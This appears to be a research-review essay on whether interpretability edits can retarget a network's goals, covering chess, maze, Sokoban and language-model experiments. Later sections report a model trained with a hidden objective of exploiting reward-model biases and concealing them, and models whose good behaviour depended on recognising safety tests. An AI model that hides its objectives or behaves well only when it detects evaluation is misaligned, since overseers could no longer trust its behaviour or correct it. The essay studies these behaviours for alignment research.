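Even a genuine search may not control what a system does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used an adapted logit lens to see which move the chess network Leela would play after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call "forgotten", the middle layers favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. The same selection rules gave 23,601 solved puzzles.

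Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square still mattered, the same attention head still carried information to the first move, and probes could still read the future move, though less accurately. In 97% of cases, the network's estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. The problem arose in the last layers, which increasingly favour safe play, whereas 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice.

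The researchers computed a direction that makes the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. Steering along it near the end of the network recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

This is the closest these chess studies come to retargeting, but it changes how cautiously the network plays rather than its goal. Carrying out Wentworth's proposal in chess would mean, as in Xu's example, making the network collect pawns and checking whether its look-ahead still works. The heads that follow piece movements should be useful for any goal, as Wentworth would predict, but the judgments about safety might not be.

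The forgotten puzzles also reveal a gap in the proposal, because changing a search's target only helps if the rest of the network uses the result. In Haiku, about 30% of the injected words never appeared at the end of the line. The injection may have been too weak in those poems, or later layers may have overridden it because the word didn't rhyme. Sandmann and colleagues could tell these explanations apart in chess because they read the network's choice after every layer. Doing the same for Haiku's failed lines would show whether "green" was ever the leading candidate.

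## What separates a planned word from an agent's goal

When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a couplet, the final goal is two lines that rhyme and make sense. Ending the second line with the planned word "rabbit" is one way to achieve that, so it is a subgoal and matters only as long as it serves the couplet.

Lindsey and colleagues replaced a subgoal when they injected "green" after a first line ending in "light". The new ending doesn't rhyme, so it worked against the aim of writing a rhyming couplet, but the model seems to have kept that aim. The prompt hadn't changed, and the model still wrote a line of verse that suits the first. If they had stopped injecting "green" and asked for another couplet, the model would presumably have rhymed as usual.

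This difference matters for alignment because an edit that replaces only a subgoal leaves the final goal in place, and the model could return to pursuing it. Similarly, a driver given a false address for the airport will go to the wrong place, but still wants to catch a flight and will turn around on noticing the mistake.

### Duration, persistence, recovery and naming

An agent's goal lasts longer than a planned word. The plan for "rabbit" lasts for one line of seven words. Some networks that play games plan much further ahead. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation that predicts the network's moves about 50 steps in advance. But that plan is for a single puzzle, whereas the aim of solving puzzles carries over to the next.

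It also matters whether the model or the researchers sustain a change in behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) sorts steering methods by form, including one that adds a fixed vector at every token after the prompt and another that adds it only within the prompt. If researchers add the vector at every token, a lasting change in behaviour may show only that they kept steering. To show that the model has adopted a new goal, they would have to stop adding the vector and see whether the change continues.

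The planning features for "rabbit" were active on one newline in one poem, whereas an agent's goal should influence its behaviour in many situations, including ones where nobody mentions the goal.

An agent with a goal looks for another route when the first one is blocked. Haiku did something like this when the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and it switched to "habit", which also rhymes. The model still aimed to rhyme, so by this test the rhyme is more like a goal than the word is. One could test "green" by forcing a different word at the end of the line and checking whether the model works "green" into the next one. If "green" was only a plan for that line, the model should drop it.

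A planned rhyme can be a single token, so researchers can look for features that promote that token. Few goals that matter for safety can be expressed in one token. For example, no single word means "finish the task without deleting the user's files".

### Moving the apparent cheese in a maze

In the classic experiment on editing an agent's target, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that takes an image of a maze as input and moves a mouse through it. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 corner. When researchers place it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

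These choices are fairly predictable. The researchers predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the two routes split. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze's layout affects which one it pursues.

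About halfway through the network, the researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels track the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. When they set one number in one channel to a large positive value, the network often headed for the matching part of the maze instead of the real cheese.

They measured this with a normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct route to a target $t$ steps away:

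$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of making the right move $a_i$ from square $s_i$. Averaged over all squares in 13×13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are not success rates. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow the route without a mistake only about 1% of the time ($0.647^{10} \approx 0.013$), though it might still arrive after a detour. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

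Mini and colleagues describe these channels as "retargetable goal representations". But the edit may have changed where the network represents the cheese as being, and left its tendency to seek cheese alone. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, use a framework that makes this distinction precise. They separate an agent's belief about its current state from how much it values the states it could reach. The best action given both is

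$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s q(s)\, g(T(s,a))$$

where $q(s)$ is the probability the agent assigns to being in state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $g$ is the value of that state. An edit to a belief changes $q$, and an edit to a goal changes $g$. Either can make a mouse turn left, so seeing it turn left in one maze can't show which of them changed.

Two other results from the maze suggest that the edits mostly affected something like a belief. The researchers copied the activity of the 11 channels from mazes with the cheese in a different place. The network went to the copied position when it was near the top-right corner but ignored it when it was far from the corner, much as it often ignores real cheese there.

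They also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. In most of the mazes they examined, the effect was the same as hiding the cheese. The vector worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the original maze, whereas an edit that removed the goal of reaching the cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

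Adding a "top-right vector", computed in a similar way, comes closer to editing a goal. It made the network more likely to go to the top-right corner. The researchers suggest that the vector raises the priority of a goal the network already has. However, they made it from a maze with an open path to the extreme corner, so it may represent only that such a path exists. Subtracting the vector did not make the network avoid the corner.

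In a network this simple, there may be no fact about whether a channel means "the cheese is here" or "go here", because the network does only one thing with the information. The edit also could not persist by itself, because the activity at this layer depends only on the current maze and the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The researchers therefore had to apply it at every step.

### Changing the route in Sokoban

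Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning without a built-in model of its rules. Unlike the maze network, it carries its internal state from one move to the next.

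They trained linear probes to read two things for every square of the board: from which direction the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Together, the readings form a map of the agent's route. To change the route, the researchers added a probe's direction $w_k$ to the network's state at a square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

For example, adding the direction for "never" marks a square as one the agent won't use. The researchers designed levels with a short route and a longer one, and the agent normally takes the short one. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and pointed the agent or a box towards the start of the longer route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. They tested 200 levels of each kind, which were 25 designs in eight orientations, and compared the results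 with those for random directions of similar size:

| Layer edited | Agent takes longer route | Same, random directions | Agent pushes box by longer route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions sometimes worked too, and their success rates for the agent's route varied widely between runs. The clearest result is for boxes at layer 3, where random directions almost never succeeded.

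These edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal. The agent took a route it wouldn't otherwise have chosen, but it still pushed every box onto a target, as the definition of success required. If researchers had changed its goal, it would have solved a different problem, such as pushing the boxes into a corner.

The unedited agent also recovers from obstructions, at least within its own plans. In some of the examples that Bush and colleagues show, it starts to plan a short route, abandons it as infeasible and plans a longer one. In others, it changes which target it plans to push a box to. The edits don't show how well an imposed plan would survive, because the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every move.

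### A goal that may be fixed in the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a network with the same design stores its future moves directly in 59 "path channels". A strong activation in a "right" channel at some square means that a box, or the agent, will move right from there. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

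They also edited channels to make the agent take a different next action, which worked in 88.1% of cases when they changed the box and agent channels together. Editing the channels that hold only the immediate next action worked in 99.7%, but these channels are like a "say rabbit" feature just before the last word of a line. These scores are for single moves, so they are weaker evidence about whole plans than the longer routes in Bush and colleagues' levels.

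The network builds a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If the route meets a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can replace it. Eight further channels mostly represent where the targets are. Editing these might send boxes to the wrong squares, but this would probably be like moving the apparent cheese, because the network would still push boxes to the squares it represents as targets.

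The aim of getting boxes onto targets may not be stored in any channel. In every level, the learned weights start a route next to each box and each target, and the goal may consist only of this behavior. The network would then resemble the design that Rohin Shah described in his discussion with Wentworth, in which the whole system is one search with a permanent goal. Researchers would have to change the weights to retarget such a network, because it has no activation representing the goal that they could replace.

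Taufeeque and colleagues changed some weights for a different purpose. They multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which let the network solve a 40×40 level even though it had only trained on 10×10 boards. This is almost the reverse of retargeting, since it changed the search process and kept the target.

### A language model with a hidden objective

Most language models don't have a final goal that researchers know in advance, so it's hard to tell whether an edit has changed a model's goal. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to have a hidden objective, and Lindsey and colleagues traced that model's circuits.

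The objective concerns reward models, networks that score a language model's responses during training. The model first trained on invented documents about a study that had supposedly found biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It was then trained to act on only some of these biases, but it began to act on the others too, and on new biases described in the prompt. This suggests that the model had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits. Training also penalized it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal them when asked.

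Chocolate in a soup recipe relates to this objective roughly as "rabbit" relates to the couplet. The chocolate is one means among many, and its use depends on the request.

Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary text, responds almost exclusively to the invented study and the biases it describes. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the feature was active in all of them. Without the conversation format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris (one of the biases concerns poems). Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the plain texts.

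This is far more persistent than any planned rhyme. But the model doesn't need to carry the objective from one conversation to the next, since the format can activate the features each time. The features also represent the biases, which isn't quite the same as representing an aim to exploit them. A model trying to avoid the biases might well have the same features active.

The researchers therefore inhibited the features to see how behaviour changed:

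| Request | Biased behaviour | Before | After inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adds a rhyme about writing the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Top law schools | Urges the user to call 911 about crimes | 42% | 6% |
| Top law schools | Urges the user to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient for a soup | Answers "chocolate" | top answer | "vegetables" instead |

The poem and emergency-call behaviours are good evidence of a general objective, because the model was never trained directly on either. The same group of features supports both, though the two behaviours have almost nothing else in common.

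The soup answer is different because the model had been trained directly to add chocolate, and most of the push towards "chocolate" came from cooking features that don't depend on the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had created a "hardwired" preference for chocolate in recipes alongside the more general circuit. Inhibiting the bias features still changed this answer, but in another recipe the cooking features might be enough to produce "chocolate" on their own. If a goal has been in place for a long time, training may have turned much of the behaviour that serves it into habits that could remain after someone edits the goal.

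Inhibition only weakens an objective. The comparable retargeting experiment would replace it by inserting features for a different aim, such as keeping answers short, and check whether the model then pursued that aim in poems, law and cooking alike. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that steering can suppress visible symptoms without changing the underlying computation. That may also happen here, since whatever makes the model exploit the biases it represents could remain while the bias features are inhibited.

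### Words in the J-space of models trained to misbehave

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for hidden objectives with the J-lens, which lists words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to output. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to get high scores from reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another that tended to write malicious code.

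These words would be useful warnings to someone checking the models, but they don't identify a goal. "Reward" and "bias" could equally come from a model considering the risk of flattering its evaluators, and "trick" doesn't show who is tricking whom. The basic lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can reveal an objective's topic more easily than the objective itself.

The lens can also show whether a model has recognized that it is being tested. In some safety evaluations, the lens displayed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had otherwise concealed, so its good behaviour in those cases had depended on recognizing the test. Researchers who edit a model's goal and then test it would have to rule out the same explanation for any good behaviour they observe.

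### Training what a model would say if interrupted

Gurnee and colleagues went on to change what appears in the J-space by training. If a model reasons silently using representations of things it might say, then training it to say something in one situation could change how it reasons in another. They call their method counterfactual reflection training:

1. Take a situation in which the model should behave ethically.
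2. Interrupt the model and ask it to reflect.
3. Train it to answer by stating a set of ethical principles.
4. Test it in the original situation without any interruption.

The model behaved better in the uninterrupted situations, even though the training had never shown it how to act in them. In those situations, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space. When the researchers removed the representations of these words, most of the improvement disappeared.

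That reversal is the most informative part of the experiment, because removing a few concepts should have made little difference if the training had made the model more cautious through some unrelated mechanism. The reversal also contrasts with the chocolate case, where direct training on a behaviour created a mechanism that didn't depend on the features for the objective. Training a model on its reflections may avoid some of this, because it never rewards the behaviour itself.

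Still, this isn't retargeting as Wentworth described it, because the method retrains the model and may change the process as well as its target. Removing the concepts also doesn't show that the model had adopted honesty as a goal. The training may only have made the model more likely to consider honesty in these situations, without changing its aims. Replacing "honest" with another principle and getting behaviour that fits it would be better evidence.

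The method also doesn't seem to work in reverse, since training a model not to say something can leave the representation in place. Marks and colleagues had trained their model not to mention the reward-model biases, but its features for those biases were active in every conversation that Lindsey and colleagues tried. Such training may only make the representation harder to find by asking the model.

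### Tracing a goal that has no single output token

An attribution graph normally starts from a token the model is about to write. This works for "rabbit" and for the hinted answer in the cosine problem, but a hidden goal may affect a long response without leading to any one word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting the graph from a more general action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion.

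The change to the method is small. A token's score is, apart from normalization, the product of the last hidden state $h$ and a vector $w_t$ for that token. One can replace $w_t$ with any other direction $d$ and trace the new number back through the network in the same way:

$$w_t^\top h \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; d^\top h, \qquad d = \bar h_{\text{action}} - \bar h_{\text{no action}}$$

Here the direction $d$ is the average state when the model performs the action minus the average when it doesn't. The direction could also come from a probe.

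The hidden-objective model would be a good test case for this. Lindsey and colleagues had to start the graph from the first word of each unwanted addition, such as the "And" that begins the rhyme about the poem. In other responses, the addition might begin with "Remember" or "By the way". A direction for "about to add something the user didn't ask for" would cover all of these additions, and the graph could show whether they have a common cause.

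The difficulty is finding a direction that corresponds to the action itself. An average over refusals, for instance, will also contain traces of the dangerous topics people ask about, and the graph might show why the model represents the topic instead of why it refuses. Hanna and Ameisen say the direction has to be causally relevant, which researchers could check by steering along it first. They note that little previous work has traced circuits from such high-level actions.

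Their own results give another reason to expect difficulty. In the Qwen-3 models, they found that choosing "an" before "accountant" and finding a rhyme use separate mechanisms, and they describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. If larger models also plan this way, researchers might have to find and edit a goal separately in each kind of task.

### Language-model agents that act over many steps

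Researchers have begun to examine goals inside language models that act. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text version of a grid with walls and a goal square. The model reasons in writing and then moves one square at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance, so its pursuit of the goal persists across at least these changes.

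Some grids test how the agent handles subgoals, including one where it has to fetch a key to get through a locked door. The agent reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key in 67.3% of runs. The agent seems to be attracted to the key even when the key no longer serves the final goal, so the line between a subgoal and a goal may be less clear in a real agent than in the definition.

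Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's hidden states. The probes recovered a coarse map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Showing that the map controls the moves would require an intervention.

Okcu and colleagues used the same model and a similar grid to compare editing the model's written reasoning with editing its hidden states. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's next action followed the inserted text. The hidden-state edits they tried had much less effect, even where probes could read the relevant information very well. For example, before the agent began to reason, a probe could tell with 100% accuracy whether it had the key.

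The researchers stopped the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. In 753 decisions where the text also announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The decision therefore doesn't exist only in the text, and there is apparently something inside the model to edit, but these edits didn't reliably control it.

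One likely reason is that the prompt states the goal and shows the whole grid, and the model can read both again at every token of its reasoning. An edit to the hidden states over a short stretch of text has to outweigh that information. A patched story prompt similarly failed to change which animal a model wrote about. An objective from training, like that of Marks and colleagues' model, isn't written in the prompt, so this obstacle wouldn't apply.

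It would also be hard to confirm that an edit had changed what the agent values. Okcu and colleagues estimated the agent's values from its behaviour, but their estimates predicted only 45.2% of its moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible moves. A moderate change in the agent's goal could easily be too small to detect given that error.

None of these 2026 experiments replaces a language-model agent's final goal and shows it pursuing a new one over many steps. Inserting different reasoning comes closest to that kind of control, but it changes one move at a time and is much like changing the instructions. Okcu and colleagues' setup also couldn't show that an edited goal lasts, because the agent starts each move from a fresh prompt with no record of earlier moves. To test that, researchers would have to let the agent keep its history, edit the goal only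 once, and then put a wall in the agent's way.
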